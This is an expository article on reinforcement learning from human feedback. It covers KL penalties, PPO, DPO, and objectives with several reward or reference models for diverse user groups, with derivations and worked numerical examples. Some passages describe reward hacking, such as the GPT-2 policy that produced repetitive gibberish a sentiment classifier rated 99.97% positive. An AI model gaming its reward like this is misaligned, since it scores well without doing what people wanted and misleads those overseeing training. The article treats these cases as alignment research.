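# Reinforcement learning with several KL constraints for aligning language models to diverse preferences, and why it is hard to compute

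## How preference training uses a reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to produce responses people prefer. Developers collect human comparisons between responses, fit a second model to predict those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. During this last stage, they keep the language model close to a frozen earlier version of itself, the reference policy, by subtracting from the score a penalty that grows as the two diverge. Standard RLHF uses one score and one reference policy. To serve people with differing preferences, researchers have tried keeping the model close to several references or imposing several limits at once, which makes the computation considerably harder. Most of the techniques involved already appear in the single-reference case.

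### From comparisons to a reward

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). Researchers in reinforcement learning call this distribution over responses a policy.

The human data usually come as preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response a labeller preferred. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed, so the team switched to asking which of four responses was best.

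To turn choices into numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength r and sets

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two responses with equal strength split the votes evenly; a gap of 1 gives the stronger response 73% of them, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters. Adding the same amount to both strengths leaves every prediction unchanged, a fact that becomes useful later.

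The reward model is a network that estimates r. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to train it. Developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the recorded pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one.

### The objective and its penalty

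With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and responses sampled from the policy. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning on example responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

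The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. It learned from a finite set of comparisons, typically between responses generated by the reference policy, and its scores become less reliable the further a response is from those. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that language quality is also known to be reasonable only near the reference policy.

Ziegler's team trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with a reward for text that a sentiment classifier rated as positive. Without the KL penalty, the policy answered quite different prompts with the same string, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. When the team replaced the penalty with a bonus for randomness, the policy produced a different sort of gibberish with the same score, so encouraging variety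 alone did not keep the output close to real language.

The same team saw the opposite failure when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact. The policy stayed fluent but produced sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, because the team had told labellers to rate such text very low. A KL penalty can therefore preserve fluency, but it does little to correct a reward that favours the wrong content.

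### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The objective above uses reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from the policy. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is the average of log[π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)] over responses sampled from the reference model. Both are measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and both are zero only when the two distributions are identical.

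Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, A and B.

| Reference (A, B) | Policy (A, B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 99%, 1% | 0.64 nats | 1.61 nats |
| 99%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |

In the top row, the policy almost never gives response B, which the reference gives half the time. Reverse KL is 0.64 nats here and would rise only to 0.69 if the policy never gave B, whereas forward KL would grow without limit as the policy's probability of B approached zero. In the bottom row, the policy gives B half the time, but the reference almost never does. In this case, reverse KL grows without limit as the reference's probability of B approaches zero.

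Reverse KL therefore suits developers who are worried about gibberish. It is also convenient because it is an average over the policy's own samples, which reinforcement learning generates anyway (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*). Its drawback is less varied responses. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning that the policy may settle on a few of the reference's likely responses, and forward KL as mass-covering, meaning that the policy has to keep some probability on all of them.

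### The optimum and why nobody computes it

For a single reference and reverse KL, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. To see that this is the optimum, solve the formula for r and substitute it into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes

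β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_opt).

The left-hand term does not depend on π, and the KL term is zero only when π equals π_opt. Maximising the RLHF objective is therefore equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to the target distribution π_opt. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this equivalence to analyse what models lose during training.

The optimal policy depends strongly on β. Suppose the reference gives response A 90% of the time and B 10%, and B earns one more unit of reward. The optimal policy gives B 45% of the time with β = 0.5 and 99.96% of the time with β = 0.1. Forward KL has a different optimum, which *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives in a form equivalent to β π_ref(y|x)/(c − r(x, y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the same example with β = 0.1, that policy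 still gives A about 9% of the time. As β approaches zero, both optimal policies concentrate on the highest-scoring responses. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, accordingly call KL regularisation a prerequisite for non-degenerate optimal policies.

For a real language model, Z(x) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Ziegler's style tasks used continuations of 24 tokens, so each prompt has more than 10^112 possible responses. Sampling from π_opt is no easier, because a language model generates each token before the rest of the response exists. Following π_opt would require computing, for each candidate token, the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the text.

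One can approximate the optimum by drawing many responses from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). Ziegler and colleagues did this to check their trained policies, but it was feasible only when the KL was small. The number of samples required grows roughly as the exponential of the KL, so a divergence of 10 nats requires about 22,000 responses per prompt, and 20 nats almost half a billion. Where the check was feasible, policies trained on two million continuations fell well short of the estimated optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

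### One step of PPO

Developers instead approach the optimum by trial and error. They cannot directly differentiate the reward with respect to the model's parameters, as they would a loss in supervised training, because a response is a sequence of discrete choices. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each policy update. One PPO step works as follows.

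1. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. Ziegler's batches held 512 or 1,024 responses.
2. The reward model reads each finished response and returns a score.
3. The policy and the frozen reference each compute the log-probability of every token in the response. The difference, multiplied by β, is the penalty. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, implementations usually spread this penalty across the tokens and add the reward-model score at the end.
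4. The algorithm estimates, for each token, how much better the outcome was than expected (the advantage). It then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio, commonly 20% up or down in one step.

The response's total reward after step 3 is r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and the average of this reward is the RLHF objective. Developers can therefore estimate the objective from sampled responses without enumerating every possible one, though the estimate is noisy. Shah's team found that how developers estimate the KL term and where they insert it can determine whether training is stable.

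PPO's clipping is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, which always compares the policy with the same fixed reference model. Clipping compares the policy with a slightly earlier version of itself, so the policy can still change a lot over thousands of steps. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calculates that at the usual setting, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.012 in one update. Repeated updates can raise it much further.

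Ziegler's team found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL, such as 6 or 10 nats, and used a controller that raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per adjustment.

### DPO: using the formula without sampling

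Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the formula for the optimum and reads it backwards. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The intractable Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly for each preference pair:

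−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, each measured against the reference model. The update is largest for pairs the current policy ranks in the wrong order. Training uses the log-probabilities of texts already in the dataset, so it needs no separate reward model or newly generated responses. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did as well or better on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

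All of this depends on having a formula for the optimum in which the unknown constant cancels. Wang and colleagues showed that a similar cancellation works for several other divergences, including forward KL, though their result does not cover every divergence. Anyone who adds more KL terms to the objective has to find the corresponding formula before using the same method. PPO can start without such a formula because, as Matrenok and colleagues classify the methods, it approximates the gradient of the objective, while DPO fits the policy to the optimum directly.

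### Training without the penalty

Some recent reinforcement learning drops the KL term, mostly in reasoning, where a program can check the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. *DAPO* argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point. *Magistral* (2025), on the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral, reports that the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, and that keeping a copy of the reference model did not justify the resources it used. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes omitting the term as common practice and reports no over-optimisation or instability from doing so. Dropping the term can work because, as *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out, checkable answers remove the need for a learned reward model, and with it the need to keep the policy where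 that model is reliable.

The evidence on the penalty is mixed even in reasoning. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and that a β of 0.0001 prevented it. In experiments on models that handle both images and text, *APO* (2025) found that removing the penalty improved reasoning scores but worsened general benchmark results. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty or none sometimes works better in mathematics. Preference training has no answer key, so the original case for the penalty still applies there.

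### Where one reward and one reference fall short

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B and 40% prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It fits the same gap whether everyone is mildly undecided or two groups hold firm and opposite views. If the reference model gives the two responses equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives A 98.3% of the time and B only 1.7%, even though 40% of people prefer B and the reward model fits the votes exactly.

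Such disagreement is common. When Ziegler's labellers chose the most positive of four continuations, two of them picked the same one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. For summaries, they agreed 46% of the time. Careless labelling may explain some of this, but the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that models can express a limited range of political views after RLHF.

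A single reference affects the optimal policy because the formula for that policy multiplies each response's weight by its probability under the reference. If the reference gives one response a million times as often as another, the rarer response needs a reward advantage of about 14β to become equally likely. If the reference never gives a response, no finite reward can make the optimal policy give it. The choice of reference can also matter when theory suggests it shouldn't. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy against keeping the old reference and steadily lowering β. The two methods have the same optimum if every stage converges, but replacing the reference worked better in practice.

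*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* likens relying on one reference model to learning a language from a single teacher, which gives consistent results but passes on that teacher's quirks and gaps. The multiplication in the formula gives this analogy some support, though it is not a measurement. The paper studies an alternative, the multi-reference objective, which subtracts a weighted sum of KL terms, one for each of several reference policies.

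## Ways to state a problem with several preferences or references

The multi-reference objective is one of several ways to state the goal of serving people who want different things. Researchers use "diverse preferences" to mean differences between qualities of an answer, between groups of people, or between models, and which objective suits a developer depends on which of these differences they face.

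### Qualities, groups and models

A single user may want an answer to be helpful, harmless, accurate and short, but these qualities can conflict (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*). The right balance also depends on the use. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a scholar, who needs a factual chatbot, with a fiction writer, who may want the opposite. It also mentions models that refuse to explain how to "kill" a process in Unix, which only means stopping a program. Developers usually handle such conflicts by fitting a separate reward model to each quality.

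Conflicts between groups' preferences are harder to settle than conflicts among one person's. A person who wants both brevity and detail can say how much of one they would give up for the other, but nobody has the same authority to decide how much one group should give up for another.

The third sense concerns the reference models. In *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Le, Tran and colleagues keep a policy close to several existing models because different models do well on different inputs. They also expect the extra references to reduce overfitting and reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly without doing what people wanted. Their problem has only one reward, and a reference model represents a group's preferences only if someone trained it to.

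### One reward for several groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) gives an impossibility argument against using a single reward for distinct groups. It measures the diversity between two groups by the total variation distance between their preference distributions. If 90% of one group and 30% of another prefer response A to B, the distance for that pair of responses is 0.6.

Fitting one Bradley-Terry reward to pooled comparisons averages the groups' preferences in proportion to their shares of the data. For rewards that are linear in a set of features, Chakraborty's team bounds the distance between the pooled reward's parameters φ and those of group u's own reward, φ_u:

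‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u)/(4D).

Here η_u is the group's share of the data, D is an upper limit on the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them. The team uses this to derive a lower bound on the alignment gap, which is how much worse the pooled policy does on the group's own objective than a policy trained for that group alone. The bound rises as the group becomes more distinctive or its share shrinks.

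"Impossibility" is a strong word for this, since no single policy can be optimal for two groups whose optimal policies differ, however many rewards went into its training. The more useful conclusion is that pooling puts more of the loss on the smaller group.

The team measured that loss by using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups and training one reward model on the mixture. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices correctly. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 48.8%, and at ten to one it fell to 42.0%, which is worse than random guessing. Accuracy for the first group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

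Their alternative is to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off:

max_π min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The algorithm sorts users into groups, fits a reward to each, and repeatedly makes a PPO update for the group with the lowest expected reward. On one dataset, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the original 57.5% of the time when judging for the first group and 60.0% for the second. A policy trained with one reward on ten-to-one data scored 55.1% and 45.1%. This comparison favors the max-min method, because its run had equal numbers of users from each group. A single reward trained on equal numbers scored 56.0% and 52.0%. The evaluation used only 50 prompts. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) later found that max-min training does significantly worse when the groups supply unequal amounts of data, although that situation was the motivation for max-min training. *SharedRep-RLHF*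 instead learns traits that the groups share, so that a small group's reward does not depend on its own data alone.

A single reward can also serve the average user poorly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assign each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and model each user's choices with a separate Bradley-Terry model, where a number s sets how sharply choices follow utility. If 32% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from B, while the other 68% get 0.1 from B and 0 from A, then with s = 10, A wins only 50.3% of the comparisons. Its average utility is nearly five times B's, but the comparisons reflect little of how strongly each user prefers a response.

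When each user supplies one comparison, Gölz and his co-authors prove that no method can guarantee an average utility closer to the best possible than a factor of about s/2. RLHF can do much worse, with a factor that grows exponentially with s in their worst case with a limit on KL. That case relies on labellers comparing responses drawn from a very different distribution from the reference policy. It is an open question how badly RLHF can do when the two distributions match. They also show that the s/2 factor is achieved by Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy inside the same KL limit.

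A single reward cannot represent some patterns of disagreement. For example, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that, for general preferences, the probability of such a cycle approaches one as the pool of annotators grows. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues by analogy with Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting rules, that no way of combining preferences is value-neutral, but concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over to RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a pooled reward already applies an unstated rule for combining preferences.

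### Four formulations

Developers can state the rule explicitly by giving each reward or reference its own weight or limit. In the table below, r is a reward, π_ref is a single reference policy, and π_1 to π_K are multiple reference policies. The weights w_i and α_k are non-negative and sum to one.

| Formulation | Problem | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Weighted rewards | Maximise E[Σ_i w_i r_i] − β KL(π‖π_ref) | A weight w_i for each reward, and β |
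| (b) Reward thresholds | Maximise E[r_1] − β KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E[r_j] ≥ b_j for every other reward | A threshold b_j for each other reward, and β |
| (c) Weighted references | Maximise E[r] − β Σ_k α_k KL(π‖π_k) | A weight α_k for each reference, and β |
| (d) KL budgets | Maximise E[r], subject to KL(π‖π_k) ≤ τ_k for every reference | A budget τ_k, in nats, for each reference |

These formulations can be combined. For example, Li and colleagues maximise a weighted sum of some rewards while imposing thresholds on others. Max-min training is close to (a), except that it keeps shifting the weight to the group currently worst off.

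### Weights on rewards

Formulation (a) is the easiest to run because a developer adds up the rewards and then trains as if there were only one. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes it out for any penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls this approach the dominant practical workaround, but says its faults include sensitivity to the rewards' scales, poor calibration between rewards, and conflicting gradients.

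The problem of scale arises because the Bradley-Terry model turns stronger agreement among labellers into a larger reward gap. Suppose 60% of labellers find response A more helpful than B, and 95% find B more concise. The fitted reward gaps are 0.41 for helpfulness and 2.94 for conciseness, so with equal weights, conciseness counts about seven times as much in this comparison.

In practice, developers choose weights by trial and error. Dhillon and colleagues describe someone who wants summaries under 100 words and keeps adjusting the weights and checking the lengths. Mixing the data instead of the rewards still sets a weighting, but hides it. Dhillon and colleagues cite work by Bai and colleagues that trained a single reward on three parts helpfulness data to one part harmlessness data.

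*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raises the further objection that fixed weights cannot reach the non-convex parts of the trade-off curve between rewards, where some of the best compromises are not optimal for any set of weights. This objection applies to the restricted set of policies that a particular network can represent. If a policy can be any distribution over responses, mixing two policies gives every weighted average of their expected rewards, so the curve has no non-convex parts.

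### Thresholds and a minimum for a protected group

Formulation (b) suits requirements that people already state as minimums. Once the policy exceeds a threshold, that threshold no longer influences the result. Under (a), by contrast, a model that is already harmless enough can still score higher by becoming more harmless and less helpful.

The thresholds in the table apply to averages. If half of a model's summaries have 50 words and half have 150, the model meets a limit of 100 words on average length. Dhillon's team distinguishes this from a limit on every response, which is difficult to achieve in practice, and from a chance constraint, which requires, say, 95% of responses to comply. A developer can turn a chance constraint into a constraint on an average by scoring each response 1 if it complies and 0 if it doesn't.

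Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, apply this formulation to groups of people. They collect comparisons from a target population and from a protected group, fit a reward to each, and solve

max_π E[r_1] − β KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E[r_2] ≥ J_min,

where r_1 is the population's utility, r_2 is the protected group's welfare, and J_min is the lowest acceptable average welfare. Unlike the max-min rule, this lets the population's utility decide the outcome once the group has its minimum. The guarantee concerns the average over prompts, so the group may still fare badly on particular ones.

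Choosing J_min is difficult because only differences between Bradley-Terry rewards are meaningful, so a threshold such as 0.5 means nothing without a fixed zero point. One solution is to require a minimum improvement over the reference policy, E_π[r_2] − E_ref[r_2] ≥ Δ, which does not depend on the zero point. Max-min training has a similar problem, since which group counts as worst off depends on the zero point of each group's reward.

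Latham and Moharrami's experiment used a public dataset that records which of two responses is safer and which is more helpful. They maximised safety subject to a floor on helpfulness. The reference policy had an average helpfulness score of −0.887, and always picking the more helpful candidate would have given about −0.545. They set the floor at −0.647, 70% of the way from the first score to the second. They acknowledge that this is not an externally calibrated welfare floor. The experiment also used two qualities rather than two groups. To protect an actual group, a developer would need comparisons from its members and a reason for choosing 70% over another figure.

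Theory for problems like this usually assumes Slater's condition, which says that at least one policy satisfies every constraint by a positive margin. In the group-welfare problem, some policy must give the group an average welfare of at least J_min + ρ, for some ρ > 0. With one minimum and a short list of candidate responses, this is easy to check by computing the average welfare when the policy always picks the response with the highest r_2 and seeing whether it exceeds J_min. With several minimums, the same policy must satisfy all of them, so finding a separate policy for each is not enough.

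The condition guarantees a finite Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative weight on the constraint that gives the weighted problem the same solution as the constrained one. Latham and Moharrami show that this weight is at most (G − J)/ρ, where G is the best value of the objective without the constraint and J is the value that the policy with slack ρ achieves. For the same J, halving the slack doubles the bound, so a threshold close to the limit of what any policy can achieve may require a very large weight.

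### Several references, and the old policy

Formulation (c) keeps the reward unchanged and changes what the policy stays close to. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* and Le and colleagues both assume one reward for all the references. The optimal policy then depends on the weights α_k, but a weight of 0.5, for example, doesn't correspond to anything a user could ask for. Le and colleagues list setting the weights as one of three main obstacles and say it requires extensive tuning. For the methods in their comparison that used fixed weights, they tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on one dataset and kept the best.

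Not every second KL term makes a multi-reference problem. Like PPO's clipping, a KL term can instead limit how far the policy moves from its own previous version, which is the typical reference in classical PPO according to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025). Some algorithms penalise divergence from both that version and the fixed reference. One of the updates that Li's team uses has the form

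maximise E[S] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − c KL(π‖π_t),

where S is a combined reward, π_t is the policy from the previous round, and c controls the size of the step. The two penalties look alike, but π_t moves after every round. If training settles down, the new policy equals the old one and the last term is zero, so c affects how the policy gets there and not where it ends up. The fixed reference still affects the final policy, as does every reference in (c).

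### Penalties and budgets

Formulation (d) replaces the weights with limits in nats, which at least have a definite meaning. If the reference gives each of two responses half the time, a budget of 0.69 nats is just enough for a policy to always give the same one. It is less clear how many nats a developer should allow for a long response. Also, if two references are far enough apart, no policy satisfies both budgets. Outside language models, *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (2024) imposes KL constraints on diffusion models, which generate data such as images by removing noise in steps. It likewise assumes that some model satisfies the constraints strictly.

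Formulations (c) and (d) are closely linked. Give each budget a Lagrange multiplier λ_k and consider

E[r] − Σ_k λ_k (KL(π‖π_k) − τ_k).

For fixed multipliers, the terms λ_k τ_k are constants, so if at least one multiplier is positive, maximising this expression is the same as solving (c) with β = Σ_k λ_k and α_k = λ_k/β. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and KL is convex, so under Slater's condition there are multipliers for which the solution of (d) also maximises this expression.

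Conversely, a policy that solves the penalised problem (c) also solves the constrained problem when each budget equals that policy's KL from the corresponding reference. Gölz and colleagues prove this for a single reference, and the same reasoning extends to several. If another policy stayed within all the budgets and earned more reward, it would also score higher on (c), which is impossible because the first policy is optimal for (c).

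But a developer who fixes the weights learns these budgets only after training. Suppose a single reference gives two responses equally often and β = 1. If one response has a reward 1 unit higher, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference is 0.11 nats, and if the reward is 3 units higher, it is 0.50 nats. The same β therefore meets a budget of 0.2 nats only in the first case. With several references, the weighted sum can also hide an imbalance, because under equal weights, divergences of 1 and 9 nats give the same total penalty as 5 and 5.

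In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) needed seven training runs to find a penalty weight that made a neural network 50% sparse (half of its parameters zero), to within one percentage point. A method that adjusts the weight during training can do this in one run. With several constraints, a developer has to choose the weights jointly.

In some problems the search cannot succeed. Their example is to minimise cos x for angles between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping sin x below a limit between 0 and 1. If the penalty coefficient on sin x is below 1, the solution is 90 degrees, which breaks the limit. If it is above 1, the solution is 0 degrees, which puts sin x much further below the limit than necessary. No fixed coefficient gives the angle in between that solves the problem. This cannot happen in (d) when the policy can be any distribution, because that problem is convex.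 That guarantee does not extend to the parameters of a neural network.

Ramirez and his co-authors also argue that it is easier to hold someone to a stated limit, because relaxing it is a visible change, while lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning. They restrict their case to non-negotiable requirements and accept penalties for soft preferences and regularisers. Staying close to a reference model is usually a regulariser, so (c) is reasonable when the references provide general guidance. Budgets make more sense when someone can say how far from a particular reference is too far.

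## The optimal policy under several KL penalties

DPO depends on a formula for the optimal policy, so Le and colleagues needed one for several reference models. They wrote that an exact formula was hard to derive because KL is non-linear, and they solved a simpler problem that gives a lower bound on the true objective. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues later published the exact solution in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*. The solution has the same form as the one for a single reference model, and its derivation takes only a few lines.

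### Reducing several references to one

Take a single prompt and write π(y) for π(y|x). The weighted sum of reverse KL terms is, by definition,

Σ_k α_k KL(π‖π_k) = Σ_k α_k Σ_y π(y) [log π(y) − log π_k(y)].

The term log π(y) is the same for every reference. Since the weights sum to one, adding the terms up leaves exactly one copy of it:

Σ_y π(y) [log π(y) − Σ_k α_k log π_k(y)].

A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product of powers, so this equals

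Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / Π_k π_k(y)^α_k].

The product in the denominator is the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities that the references give to y. Unless the references are identical, these means add up to less than one across all responses, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. Call their total F and divide by it:

F = Σ_y Π_k π_k(y)^α_k, and π_G(y) = Π_k π_k(y)^α_k / F.

Replacing the product with F π_G(y) gives

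Σ_k α_k KL(π‖π_k) = KL(π‖π_G) − log F.

F depends on the references and their weights but not on the policy. Maximising the multi-reference objective is therefore the same as maximising E[r] − β KL(π‖π_G), which is ordinary RLHF with π_G as the combined reference. The optimal policy is

π_opt(y) = π_G(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one.

KL is non-linear in the policy, as Le's team said, but the non-linear part, π log π, is the same in every term. The references affect the objective only through a weighted average of their log-probabilities. The reduction to a single reference requires every KL term to run in the same direction. If one term is a reverse KL to one model and another is a forward KL to a second model, no single combined reference can replace the two.

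He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, use the same reduction to keep a policy close to both its starting point π_0 and its previous version π_t. With weights α and 1 − α, the combined reference is proportional to π_0^α π_t^(1−α), so it changes as the policy improves. If training converges, the final policy is the optimum for a KL penalty to π_0 alone, with the smaller coefficient αβ.

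The exact solution also gives the maximum value of the objective, β log Σ_y Π_k π_k(y)^α_k exp(r(y)/β). Aminian and colleagues suggest choosing the weights α_k for each prompt by maximising this value. However, the value is convex in the weights, so it is highest when all the weight is on one reference, and the rule picks a single reference instead of combining them.

### The harmonic mean and a worked example

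The lower bound that Le's team used follows from the concavity of the logarithm. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so for each response

Σ_k α_k log(1/π_k(y)) ≤ log Σ_k α_k/π_k(y).

Replacing the left-hand side with the right-hand side overstates the penalty and so understates the objective. The resulting problem also reduces to one with a single reference, but that combined reference is proportional to the weighted harmonic mean, 1/(Σ_k α_k/π_k(y)).

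The table compares the combined references for a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, and two equally weighted references. It includes the arithmetic mean, which is the combined reference under forward KL. The last column gives the optimal probability of B when B earns one more unit of reward than A or C and β = 1.

| Reference | A | B | C | Optimal probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
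| π_1 alone, reverse KL | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 40% |
| π_2 alone, reverse KL | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 40% |
| Geometric mean (exact, reverse KL) | 0.363 | 0.274 | 0.363 | 51% |
| Harmonic mean (lower bound, reverse KL) | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.318 | 61% |
| Arithmetic mean (exact, forward KL) | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 45% |

The geometric mean is √(0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.265, for response A, 0.2 for B, and 0.265 for C. Their total, F, is 0.729, and dividing each mean by F gives the third row.

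When all three responses have the same reward, the optimal policy is the combined reference. B is then the least likely response under the exact solution but the most likely under the harmonic mean. The bound is exact for B, where the references agree, but overstates the penalty by 0.41β for A and C, where they disagree. The harmonic mean therefore shifts probability toward responses on which the references agree. A developer might want that, but it is a different objective from the weighted sum of KL terms.

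The error is small in this example. The harmonic-mean policy has an average KL of 0.335 nats from the two references, against a minimum of 0.316. The error can be much larger for long responses. Suppose one reference gives a response a log-probability of −50 and the other gives it −150. Before normalisation, with equal weights, the geometric mean has a log-probability of −100 and the harmonic mean −149.3. Raising the first reference's weight to 0.9 moves the geometric mean to −60 but the harmonic mean only to −147.7. When the references disagree this strongly, the lower probability almost determines the harmonic mean, whatever the weights.

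DPO no longer needs the lower bound. With the exact solution, the loss for a preference pair is

−log σ( β[log π(y_w) − Σ_k α_k log π_k(y_w)] − β[log π(y_l) − Σ_k α_k log π_k(y_l)] ).

F and Z cancel because they are the same for both responses. This loss uses the same log-probabilities as the harmonic version but avoids the reciprocals of tiny probabilities.

There is less evidence on whether the exact version trains better models. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, note that Aminian's experiments use only two references. Their own experiments use seven. On a safety dataset, ordinary DPO with a single reference predicted preferences better than every multi-reference method they tried, for six of the seven references. This is discouraging for multiple references in general, but the experiments did not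 test the geometric mean, since the methods used either the harmonic mean or a weighted sum of separate DPO losses.

### Budgets that no policy can meet

The identity also implies that no policy can meet KL budgets whose weighted average is below −log F. KL(π‖π_G) is never negative, so the weighted average of a policy's divergences from the references is at least −log F, and only π_G reaches that minimum.

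In the three-response example, −log F is 0.316 nats, and no policy's average KL from the two references can be lower than that. No policy can therefore be within 0.3 nats of both. The geometric mean is 0.316 nats from each, so 0.316 nats is the smallest KL budget a developer could set for both references.

Unequal budgets require a check at other weights, since F changes with them. Suppose the budgets are 0.1 nats for π_1 and 0.6 for π_2. With equal weights their average is 0.35, which is above the minimum of 0.316. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, however, the average budget is 0.25 and the minimum is 0.262, so no policy meets both. In general, a policy that satisfies all the budgets exists when

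Σ_k α_k τ_k ≥ −log F

for every choice of weights, and only then. For two references with equal budgets, the smallest feasible budget is the largest value of −log F over all weights. Statisticians call this the Chernoff information, and use it to measure how quickly repeated samples reveal which of two distributions produced them.

The smallest equal budget tends to grow with the length of the response. If a response were 100 independent choices like the one in the table, the 100 values of F would multiply, and the smallest equal budget would be 31.6 nats. The tokens of a real response are not independent, but modest disagreements about each token can add up to a large divergence over a paragraph, so a budget that can be met for one-line answers may be impossible to meet for essays.

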